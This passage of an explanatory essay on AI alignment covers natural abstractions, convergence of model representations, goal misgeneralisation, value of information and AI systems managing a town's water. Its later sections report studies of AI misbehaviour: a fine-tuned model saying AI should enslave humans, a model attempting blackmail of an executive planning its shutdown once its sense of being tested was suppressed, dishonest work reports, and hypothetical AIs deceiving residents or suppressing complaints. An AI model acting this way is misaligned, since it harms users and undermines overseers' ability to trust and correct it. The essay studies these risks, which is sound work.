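Suppose another AI makes the same predictions about the readings but explains them with different variables, such as the angle of a wheel or the current in a motor. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if these variables fully account for the connection between the two batches, they also determine the gate's position, in this example to within about 0.01 bits. This is because both batches carry information about the position, and variables that fully account for the connection must contain any information the batches share.

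They also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. The other AI could use the first batch of readings as its explanatory variable, or the second. So a latent that is guaranteed to be derivable from the other AI's variable must be derivable from each batch alone.

The theorem makes translation possible in one direction, but the second AI's variables may contain a great deal that the first AI has no concept for. Not every set of observations has a natural latent, either. A particular resident of the valley is plausibly something like a natural latent, since her face and her voice each identify her. It is much less certain that the category of persons, with the boundaries that matter to ethics, is one too.

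### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires both agents to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Jenner and colleagues had already shown why this matters, using the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Either particle's position is enough to work out which side the other is on, so this information is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in those coordinates the redundancy disappears. A theory of natural concepts needs a way to choose the right description, and this theorem doesn't provide one.

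Jenner and colleagues also point out that information theory does not account for how hard a translation is to carry out. A code that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse preserves all the information in a message. Two AIs' concepts could therefore be equivalent in information theory even if nobody could in practice translate one set into the other. Programmers who want to locate "person" in a neural network need a translation they can compute.

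Another of their criticisms is that Wentworth's earlier theorems concerned what remains relevant at an infinite distance, whereas a gear's speed matters only nearby. This criticism applies less to the 2025 theorem, which works with finite data and allows for approximation.

There was also no theorem showing that learning systems acquire natural abstractions, or that these are distinct concepts rather than a continuous range. In *Brief responses to the critiques*, Wentworth largely accepts that several of his key claims lack theoretical support. Wentworth and Lorell's later paper offers an intuition about learning instead of a proof. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between two sets of observations, so a system with limited capacity would do well to use it. This is plausible, but Jenner and colleagues cite an experiment in which neural networks with the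 same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of a simple algebraic task.

### Trees and justice

Some concepts may also be more natural than others. One commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* argues that an AI and humans are likely to share a concept only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes. The concept of a tree probably does, but the concept of justice probably also depends on human social instincts, which came from a long and haphazard evolutionary history that an AI didn't have.

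Another commenter describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island to one side of their route and track how its position changes against the stars. Western anthropologists, used to seeing the sea from above on a chart, found this very hard to understand, and some thought the imaginary island was an emergency harbour. The two groups pictured the voyage differently, although both were human and could cross the same ocean.

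One reply is that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. Someone who has lived only on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but will learn it from a few examples, without ending up with a slightly different concept. This would explain how children learn words so quickly. The claim fits snow better than justice, since people who use the word "justice" fluently disagree for decades about what it covers.

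A concept that starts out as a human peculiarity can also become natural because people act on it. For example, an AI that rations water in a drought will predict complaints badly unless it understands what residents consider fair. It therefore has a reason to learn the human concept of fairness as long as it has to deal with humans.

The concept of a person seems to depend partly on observable patterns, as "tree" does, and partly on its purpose, as "justice" does. Almost any system that observes a town would benefit from representing human bodies as units, because they stay together, move about and talk. But whether a patient in a permanent coma or an exact copy of someone's mind counts as a person depends much more on what the concept is for.

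### Do trained models converge?

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different AI systems will represent the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that this was already happening. They compared 78 vision models and found that the more tasks a model could solve, the more its representations resembled those of other capable models. They proposed that different kinds of models were converging on a single statistical model of reality.

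Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. The overlap was generally larger for better language models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or about 1.6 matches out of ten on average. They left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

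"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different AI models to converge on similar representations. The more tasks a model must do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. The paper also proves convergence for an idealised world in which every event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one description, but it concedes that real images and texts can convey different things. Perhaps no description can capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see what picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

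In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with much larger collections. The original test used 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so two models could pick the same neighbour because nothing closer was available. Given more choice, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. When the tests compared ten nearest neighbours across vision and language models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models that both handled text, or both handled images, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collections, so the measure itself didn't cause the drop.

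Agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1 per cent of the collection, so that it grew as the collection did. Vision and language models therefore group things into similar broad categories but arrange the contents of those categories differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. The original upward trend also did not continue in recent language models when Koepke and colleagues ranked them by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though it partly continued on older tests of language prediction and common sense.

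These results weaken the claim of a single shared representation more than they weaken Wentworth's hypothesis, which requires only that models share concepts such as "car". But broad agreement isn't enough for every purpose, because an AI that distinguishes people from pumps as reliably as we do could still disagree with us about which people are most alike, or which of two injuries is worse.

Some of the apparent convergence was also a statistical effect. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for the tendency of larger models to score higher on similarity by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the trend towards convergence in measures of overall geometry but left a clear one in measures of near neighbours. The models increasingly agreed on which items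 were close together, though not on how close. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing an item's ten nearest neighbours out of about a thousand items is still a test of broad categories.

A model's training data may matter more than its size. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a text model with 109 million parameters on the text accompanying 940 million web images. It scored 0.184 for agreement with vision models, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters.

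### Moving a concept from one model to another

Two models could represent elephants similarly but use those representations differently. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this by intervening in the models. For each word, they calculated the change to a model's internal state that would most increase its tendency to produce that word. They did the same for the categories of image classifiers that had never seen text. They used some of the words to find a rotation that lined up the two sets of changes, and applied it to categories they had left out.

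The transfer worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of models. Adding a rotated change from a language model to an image classifier multiplied the odds of the intended category by about 20, on average. On a logarithmic scale, this effect was 23 per cent as strong as that of the classifier's own change. Transfers from classifiers to language models were 20 per cent as strong as the language models' own changes. About two-thirds of the effect also applied to closely related categories. When Murphy and Brostow looked only at the part that didn't, the intended category ranked above all its relatives in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance.

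The image classifiers were trained without text, but people had chosen the 1,000 categories the classifiers learned. Murphy and Brostow found no such alignment in vision models trained on unlabeled images, although those models' internal activity did resemble that of language models. Human labels may therefore explain some of the agreement.

Most of the evidence comes from models trained on human writing and on photographs of things that interest people. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that reason like humans, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The experiments show that very different models can learn human concepts from human records, but they are much weaker evidence about an AI that learned about a valley only from flow meters.

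### What language models miss

Direct comparisons with people give similar results. In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues showed AI models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out, a task psychologists also give to people. They collected 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects and used them to place each object on 66 scales. Many of the scales were easy to interpret, and the objects formed groups much like those in human judgements. The scales also helped predict activity in areas of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places.

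Qihui Xu and colleagues found a more uneven match in the same year when they compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The models came closest on features that don't depend directly on the senses or movement, such as how pleasant a word is. They did worse on sensory features, such as how strongly people experience something by touch or smell, and worst on motor features, such as how much an action involves the hands or feet. Models also trained on images did better on visual features.

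This is evidence of causal dependence, since learning without senses seems to leave some parts of a concept less human. But it doesn't show that an AI needs a body that can die, because images improved the visual ratings and a camera has no stake in what it records. Touch sensors and robot limbs might also help with the other features, though this study didn't test them.

The gap may also matter less for some purposes than for others. Text alone can teach an AI a good deal about the senses. Huh and colleagues found that language models arrange colours much as people perceive them. An AI could know that scalding water is agonising, and at what temperature it burns a child, even if its touch rating for "scald" differed from people's. The greater risk is that it would miss bodily facts that people rarely write down. For example, the valley's AI might have read a great deal about thirst but little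 about how hard it is to carry two full buckets up four flights of stairs.

People and language models may also simplify the world differently. Someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near a playground may remember only "big scary dog near kids". *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how people and language models trade meaning for this kind of compression. It found that models form broad categories much as people do but are worse at finer distinctions, such as how typical a robin is as a bird. By its measures, models compress information more efficiently than people, who keep details that look wasteful. The paper warns that these measures don't capture every aspect of human abstraction.

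The example of the dog shows why efficiency isn't a neutral standard. The listener forgot the breed and colour but remembered the danger to the children. One of Wentworth's commenters notes that the best way to compress information without losing any doesn't depend on what you value, but the best choice of what to discard does. Two systems with different goals could therefore form different summaries of the same town, even if both learned equally well.

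### Which concept a goal attaches to

Even if an AI has the right concept, its goal may be based on a different one. Training rewards behaviour, so if two things always occur together in training, pursuing either one earns the same reward. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping skilfully over the obstacles.

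Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had produced the same rewards in every training level, so the rewards did not favour the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a small share of training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

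Language models have far richer concepts than the CoinRun agent, so training can make their behaviour depend on much stranger things. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The trained model then gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, and some answers said that AI should enslave humans.

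In a comparison experiment, the requests explained that the insecure code was for a class on computer security. Training on these examples didn't produce the wider misbehaviour, although the code was just as insecure. The difference suggests that the original training had strengthened something like "an assistant that harms its user" rather than just "insecure code". Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters, and could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by strengthening or weakening that pattern.

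This case shows that a model's concepts affect what it learns from its training. GPT-4o had learned about villains from human writing, and a narrow set of examples was enough to make it act like a villain. Sharing our concepts has risks as well as benefits, because those concepts include cruelty and deceit. The case isn't a textbook example of goal misgeneralisation, since the researchers weren't trying to teach a good goal, and a tendency to give nasty answers needn't be a final goal.

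### Knowing what a person is

Language models had some concept of a person long before they could hold a conversation. *Asking without Telling* (2020) used a simple classifier to sort the representations of two early language models, BERT and ELMo, into groups that nobody had named in advance. One of the resulting distinctions matched whether a name belonged to a person. This concept is limited and closer to grammar than to ethics, but later models have learned much more about what people want and fear.

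According to Jenner and colleagues, if an AI represents human values in a simple way, aligning it would mainly mean pointing its goal at that representation. In an especially fortunate case, even crude methods might work. If human values have no counterpart in the AI's ontology, programmers would need to teach it those concepts first.

Having the concept of a person wouldn't make an AI care about people. It would also need a goal that refers to them. Similarly, Yoshida and Man's simulated agents learned to read a hungry partner's expression, but this didn't give them a motive to feed the partner.

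Programmers who do give an AI a goal about people must also make sure that it hasn't instead learned to pursue something that usually accompanies them. Suppose they train the valley's AI to keep every resident supplied with water, and measure its success using the list of customer accounts. Every household has an account during training, so supplying residents and supplying accounts earn the same reward. Later, a landlord closes his account while three tenants are still living in the building. An AI that had learned to supply residents would keep the water on, but one that had learned to supply accounts would shut the valve, even if it correctly predicted that the tenants would soon be thirsty.

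## What an AI attends to, given its goal

The AI that shut the landlord's valve had predicted that his tenants would be thirsty. An AI that wants only to supply accounts might never make that prediction, because working out who will be thirsty takes sensing and computing that it could use to find leaks. Every real agent has to select what it attends to, because its sensors cover a small part of the world and it can process only some of what they record. Its goal determines what is worth sensing and processing.

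### What a fact is worth

Decision theorists measure the worth of a fact by how much it improves an agent's choices. The value of information is the utility the agent can expect if it learns the fact before acting, minus the utility it can expect if it acts without it:

$$\mathrm{VOI}=\mathrm{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathrm{E}[U\mid a,x]\Big]-\max_a \mathrm{E}[U\mid a]$$

Here x is whatever the agent might learn. If the same action is best for every possible x, the two terms are equal and the information is worth nothing.

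Suppose the valley's AI sets the pumps to high or low each morning. Demand for water is equally likely to be high or low, and the AI scores 1 if the setting matches demand and 0 if it doesn't. Without any information, it can expect to score 0.5. If it knew the demand, it would always score 1, so knowing demand is worth 0.5. Posts on the town's online noticeboard show whether residents are in a holiday mood, which predicts demand with 80 per cent accuracy. An AI that follows this sign scores 0.8 on average, so the sign is worth 0.3. Residents' quarrels with their sisters may matter to the people involved, but they are unrelated to demand, so knowing about them is worth nothing to the AI.

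An AI with this goal could read the noticeboard every morning and become excellent at judging the town's mood, although its utility function contains nothing about the residents. It would keep reading only as long as the noticeboard was useful. Suppose the operators install a meter that predicts demand with 90 per cent accuracy, and its errors are independent of the noticeboard's. When the two disagree, the meter is right about 69 per cent of the time, so the AI should always follow the meter and has no more reason to read the noticeboard.

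The value of the same posts depends on the AI's goal. If the goal were the residents' health, a complaint about stomach cramps could be worth reading even if it had nothing to do with demand, provided the AI could do something about the cause.

### The price of attention

These calculations treat information as free. Economists who study "rational inattention" put a price on it. As *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) sets out the problem, an agent maximises its expected payoff minus the cost of the information it uses. In the notation used here, the agent chooses which signals to receive, and how to act on them, so as to maximise

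$$\mathrm{E}[U]-\lambda\, I(\text{signal};\text{state})$$

I is the mutual information between the signal and the state of the world, which is how much the signal reduces the agent's uncertainty about that state on average. *Identification and Estimation of A Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2020) interprets it as the number of yes-or-no questions that the signal answers. Each bit subtracts λ from the agent's payoff.

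In the pump example, learning demand for certain takes one bit. If a bit costs 0.5, certainty costs exactly as much as it gains, and the AI might as well guess. It does better with a rougher signal. The best accuracy, q, satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=2^{1/\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.5 this gives an accuracy of 80 per cent, the same as the noticeboard's. Such a signal carries about 0.28 bits. Subtracting λ times that, about 0.14, leaves the AI with 0.66 rather than 0.5. If λ falls to 0.1, the best accuracy rises to 99.9 per cent. The fact about the sisters is not worth learning at any λ above zero.

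An agent may also ignore some of its options when information is hard to get. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* calls the options an agent has any chance of choosing its "consideration set". If demand is low on only one day in ten and each bit of information reduces the AI's utility by 0.5, the AI does best to leave the pumps on high every day without checking anything. If each bit reduces its utility by only 0.25, it does better to look for the days of low demand, so making information easier to get leads an agent to notice rarer events.

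The formula applies the same penalty to every bit of information, though in practice a bit from a flow meter is much easier to obtain than one from a microphone in somebody's kitchen. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) points out that what the agent should learn depends on how the theorist models this penalty. The formula also assumes that the agent already knows how each signal relates to the states it cares about. A real AI that had never suspected a link between the noticeboard and demand wouldn't think to check, so it could overlook useful signals as well as useless ones.

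### Models that leave people out

An AI must also decide what to put in its world model. If the model is trained to predict everything the AI's sensors will record, it might use most of its capacity to predict the clouds in a camera's view of the reservoir. Grimm and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity should instead model what matters for planning.

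Their test uses the Bellman update, a standard step in working out how good a state is:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s)=\mathrm{E}\big[r+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

Given a policy and a provisional value for each state, an agent can update a state's value by adding the expected reward to the discounted value expected from the next state. Two models of the environment are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if they produce the same updates, even if they differ in every other way.

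For example, a festival and a heatwave might both raise the town's demand by a third. If they have the same effect on the reward and on the value of the next state, the AI's model can treat them as one condition, "high demand", even though they are very different events for the people in the town. If the festival ends at midnight and the heatwave lasts a week, the model has to distinguish them, but only by how long they last. Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle helps explain the success of several earlier systems. One is MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which plans with a learned model that doesn't have to reproduce the board.

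The more policies and functions the test includes, the fewer models pass it, until only an exact model of the environment does. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) relaxes the test by requiring a model to give the right long-run value for each policy under one fixed reward, but not to get every intermediate update right. Many models can pass this test even when it covers all policies, and any of them is good enough to find the best policy, even if it leaves out much of the environment. An AI with a single goal could therefore run the waterworks perfectly with a model that represents the whole town as one number, the rate at which it draws water.

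### Good regulators

An older result seems to support the opposite view. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a paper that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If so, an AI that regulates a town's water would have to model the town.

The theorem shows much less than the title suggests. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes its set-up as a system, a regulator, disturbances from outside and the resulting outcomes. A good regulator minimises the entropy of the outcomes, which makes them as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. They interpreted this rule from states to actions as a model of the system.

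By this standard, a regulator that keeps a reservoir empty is a good one, because the outcome is perfectly predictable even if it is undesirable. The proof covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, and *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that the original version assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state. The fixed rule could also prescribe the same action in every state, as *General agents contain world models* points out, so a pump that always runs at one speed would count as a model of the town.

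Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) offer a replacement in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. An observer decides which joint states of the agent and its environment are good, such as those where a room is between 19 and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if some of these good states form a set that the agent and environment never leave once in it. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to sensor input. This also holds for an agent that regulates its own body.

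The beliefs an observer can attribute to a good regulator can be trivial, however. A dam's spillway, a fixed channel that carries off water above a certain height, may keep the reservoir from overflowing for a century without sensing anything. An observer can attribute to it one unchanging belief, that the reservoir is in some state the spillway can handle. So an AI can be a good regulator in this sense without representing the people its actions affect.

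### What a wide range of goals requires

There is a stronger argument for broad models in *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their theorem that a versatile agent's behaviour reveals a model of its environment also limits how inaccurate that model can be. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate that someone could recover from the agent's choices. Then

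$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For goals with up to n steps in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the agent's model estimates the probability of an event whose true probability is 0.5 with an error of at most about 0.07. The agent needs a more accurate model to achieve longer goals or fail less often.

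But for a rare event with a probability of 0.01, the same agent's error could be as large as 0.015, more than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited skill or foresight needn't learn about such events at all. An AI could manage the valley's ordinary business very well and still treat it as impossible for a child to climb into the intake channel.

The length of the goals matters too. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent has to bring about only the immediate next state, its choices can be optimal without revealing anything about these probabilities. They trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers still recovered fairly accurate models of the environment from them. The models' average error fell as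 the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The original proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims to remove this restriction. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows that an agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

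This result is compatible with value equivalence, because the two concern different tasks. An agent that serves one fixed reward can discard whatever doesn't affect that reward, but an agent that must be ready for almost any goal can't safely discard much, because the next goal might depend on it. How much an agent can discard depends on the range of goals it could achieve if it tried, which may be far wider than its final goal. An AI that cares only about the reservoir's level, but could also win an election or nurse a patient, would need a good model of people.

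### Would a very capable AI overlook people?

A narrow controller will normally overlook people, but the argument for expecting this weakens as an AI becomes more capable. Better hardware and algorithms make information easier to get and use, and once it is easy enough, even a slight effect on the goal is worth tracking. A capable AI can also combine weak clues. With the 90 per cent meter in place, the noticeboard alone added nothing, and neither would any other independent sign with 80 per cent accuracy, such as traffic on the valley road. But when the noticeboard and the traffic both contradict the meter, they are right 64 per cent of the time, so using both raises the AI's score from 0.9 to 0.928.

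People's choices also have unusually large effects. A resident can open a hydrant, sue the operators, vote for a new dam or cut the power, and the further ahead an AI plans, the more of its plans will depend on such choices. Once it has modelled people well enough to predict them, it can also plan to influence them. An AI built on a language model would start out knowing a great deal about people from their writing.

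A very capable AI that shared a world with people would probably model them in considerable but uneven detail, even if it was indifferent to them. An AI whose only goal was to keep a reservoir's level steady might know to the minute when people on each street shower, and which councillor is likely to lose patience in a drought. It would represent residents' suffering where this changed what they did, so it might predict an angry crowd very well. It would have much less reason to find out that a woman was ill from the water if she told nobody.

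An AI with a small, well-shielded task could still leave people out of its model. If the reservoir had no public access and the outflow was steady, modeling the town might never help the AI enough to justify the effort. The AI would then have no warning of harm to the residents and no reason to look for such harm.

### A workspace in language models

Researchers can now observe some of this selection inside language models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce it later. About 25 of these patterns are active at a time in the model's middle layers, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in its activity.

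This small part of the activity has a large role in reasoning. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers compare these patterns to a global workspace, which some neuroscientists think the brain uses to share selected information among its specialised processes.

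The task affects what enters the workspace. In one experiment, the model continued a passage and broke its lines at about the right length, so it must have been tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the workspace. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Changing the numbers in the workspace from the forties to the sixties changed this answer to 65, but the same change did not affect where the model broke its lines.

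The workspace is also small. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the workspace held only about six at a time. When a list switched from animals to colours, the colours replaced the animals within a few words.

These results fit the idea that a limited system selects information according to its task, but they don't show that the model weighs advantages against disadvantages. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what mechanism determines which representations enter the workspace. The line-length experiment also shows that a model can use information that never enters the workspace. If an auditor found no trace of residents in the workspace of the valley's AI, the AI could still be relying on information about them.

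### Noticing without a known motive

Gurnee and colleagues found that when a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" became active in the model before it had finished reading the message. With a dose of 1,000 mg, the words were "safe" and "safely". An earlier version of the model, not yet trained as an assistant, showed no such reaction at that point, so the training had changed what the model detected about a person. The reaction looks like concern, but an AI whose only goal was to give answers that users rate highly would also need to detect an overdose.

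In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. As it read, words such as "leverage" and "scandal" became active in its workspace, yet it didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials. "Fake" and "fictional" were also active, which suggests that the model suspected a test. When the researchers suppressed these and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. In most of the others it still refused, often on ethical grounds. The model had noticed that it could use the affair against the executive, but this alone didn't determine whether it would.

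The contents of the workspace influence behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted its work and asked for them. The model then became more honest even when nobody interrupted it. In a test where it had to report on work that included a fabricated software bug, its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing words related to ethics and reflection in the workspace raised the score to 0.22. This is good evidence that these concepts helped to produce the honest reports, but it doesn't show whether the model valued honesty for its own sake or as a means to something else.

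Such words also don't show that a model feels anything. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible moral status of AI, observe that thinking something is bad doesn't itself feel bad. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache add that Claude has no body to produce signals of pleasure or pain. An AI without feelings could still have people's well-being as a final goal, but the word "grief" in its workspace wouldn't show that it has this goal.

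To learn why an AI attends to something, we have to change what the attention is useful for. If the valley's AI kept following the residents' mood after the new meter had made their mood useless for setting the pumps, the need to forecast demand could no longer explain its interest. The AI might be concerned for the residents, or it might only have a habit left over from training. It would be stronger evidence of concern if the AI accepted a worse score on the pumps to spare the residents a harm that would never affect demand.

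## An AI set to manage an environment that contains people

Whoever puts an AI in charge of something has to give it a goal, and usually picks one that is easy to measure, such as litres pumped, profit or clicks. This can harm people in the environment in two ways. If the goal omits something they need, the AI may sacrifice it for whatever the goal includes. If the goal depends on what people do, the AI may get a better result by changing what they do or want.

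### What the goal omits

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that if a system's objective omits some of the variables it can affect, the system will often push those variables to extreme values. This is bad if people care about any of them. Russell compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this claim. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can tell a robot about only J of them, where J is less than L. They make four main assumptions:

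- The person's utility rises with every attribute.
- Every attribute uses up some of a limited capacity, so the robot can't keep raising one without eventually lowering another.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The robot keeps improving its score on the J attributes until it gets as close as possible to the best feasible score. It has no other connection to what the person wants.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute the person left out ends up at its minimum. This is because if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed capacity to raise one the person included, so the state wouldn't be final.

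That alone needn't be a disaster, because the gains might outweigh the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition, roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, the robot will eventually lower the person's utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whatever optimisation method the robot uses.

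### Ten units to share

Suppose the valley's AI has 10 units of resources to divide between water output, w, and the residents' welfare, h, which it could improve by removing lead pipes, for example. The true value of the result is

$$V=\sqrt{w}+\sqrt{h},\qquad w+h=10$$

The square roots mean that each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before.

| Water output, w | Residents' welfare, h | True value, V |
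|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

An even split of the 10 units gives the highest V, 4.47. An AI that maximises only water output will spend all 10 units on it, leaving welfare at zero and V at 3.16.

If the valley starts with only one unit of water, the AI's first few changes are improvements, and the operators might reasonably conclude that they chose a good goal. After the even split, each further unit of water does net harm. The last unit does 0.84 of net harm, more than the previous four combined. The AI's own score, w, rises steadily throughout, so it doesn't show when the changes become harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Whichever two attributes they gave the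 optimiser, it eventually made things worse than they were at the start.

### When omitted variables stay ordinary

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies to Russell that the extremes aren't inevitable. If the variables in the objective only have to reach plausible values, the AI may have no reason to do anything unusual to the rest. An AI can keep a reservoir between two widely spaced marks in many ordinary ways, most of which leave plenty of money for new pipes. Making the level vary as little as possible may also sound modest, but it is a demanding goal, because the AI gains something from controlling every disturbance, including when people take baths.

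*AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that an AI will push variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real AI does. But uncertainty gives an AI reason to be cautious only about what affects its own goal. If an AI's goal is to maximize water output and it doubts that old pumps can take full pressure, it will run them gently. Doubts about what lead in the water does to children won't affect its plans unless it expects sick children to reduce the output.

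Operators who notice an omission can add to the goal, though they may add the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose reward function slightly rewards it for reaching an instrumental goal. In the main example, the agent does best by staying at the instrumental goal indefinitely, because going on to the final goal would keep it away for a very long time. Likewise, an AI that earns a small daily reward for full water storage tanks might keep them full by supplying no water to people's taps.

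### When people become controls

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a precise account of the other danger, in which an AI gets its results by way of people. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its decision affects its utility through X. Formally, for every optimal policy there is some alternative decision d such that

$$\mathrm{E}\big[U_{X_d}\mid \text{observations}\big]\;\neq\;\mathrm{E}\big[U\mid \text{observations}\big]$$

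The left side is the utility the agent would expect if X behaved as though it had chosen d, while its actual decision still had all its other effects.

The AI in the earlier example has to match the pumps to demand and scores 0.5 on average by guessing. In this version, it has no forecast but can send every household a warning that the supply may fail tonight. People respond by filling their baths, so demand is then high 90 per cent of the time. The AI sends the warning, sets the pumps to high and scores 0.9 on average. To test for a control incentive, we calculate the score with the pumps still on high but the households behaving as they would have without the warning. That score is 0.5, so the AI gains 0.4 by controlling the residents.

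A control incentive is different from omission and from the value of information, which measures how much the AI gains by knowing what residents will do. The AI that spent all 10 units on water had no control incentive on the residents' welfare, because welfare didn't affect its score. Everitt and colleagues' definition excludes such side effects, however bad they are.

The definition covers honest influence as well as manipulation. A truthful appeal to save water in a drought also works by influencing the residents, and they may be grateful for it. The false warning is wrong because it deceives people, and the formula doesn't measure deception.

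Everitt and colleagues also provide a simple test using a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A control incentive on a variable X is possible only if some path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and drawing it requires knowing what causes what.

Applying the test to the valley shows that including people in a goal through something they do gives the AI a reason to control that behavior. Suppose the operators see that the AI has been neglecting the residents and try to correct this by deducting points for complaints. The AI's decisions now also affect its score through the residents' willingness to complain. It can improve its score by replacing lead pipes, but also by persuading people that brown water is harmless or by making the complaints line harder to reach.

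### Recommenders that change what people want

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees, already manage an environment that consists largely of people's attention. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system whose goal is clicks. The posts it selects affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the number of clicks. Emotional users may be easier to predict, so the system could get more clicks by making users emotional.

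Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this with simulated users. The users' preferences shifted towards whatever they expected to enjoy given the content on offer. Users with particular preferences also chose more predictably, which let a recommender engage them more. One recommender optimised only for immediate engagement, while another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. Carroll and colleagues trained a third on a goal that also gave weight to how well the chosen items suited the preferences users had at the start and those they would have developed if shown items at random.

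| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' initial preferences | Value by preferences formed with random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

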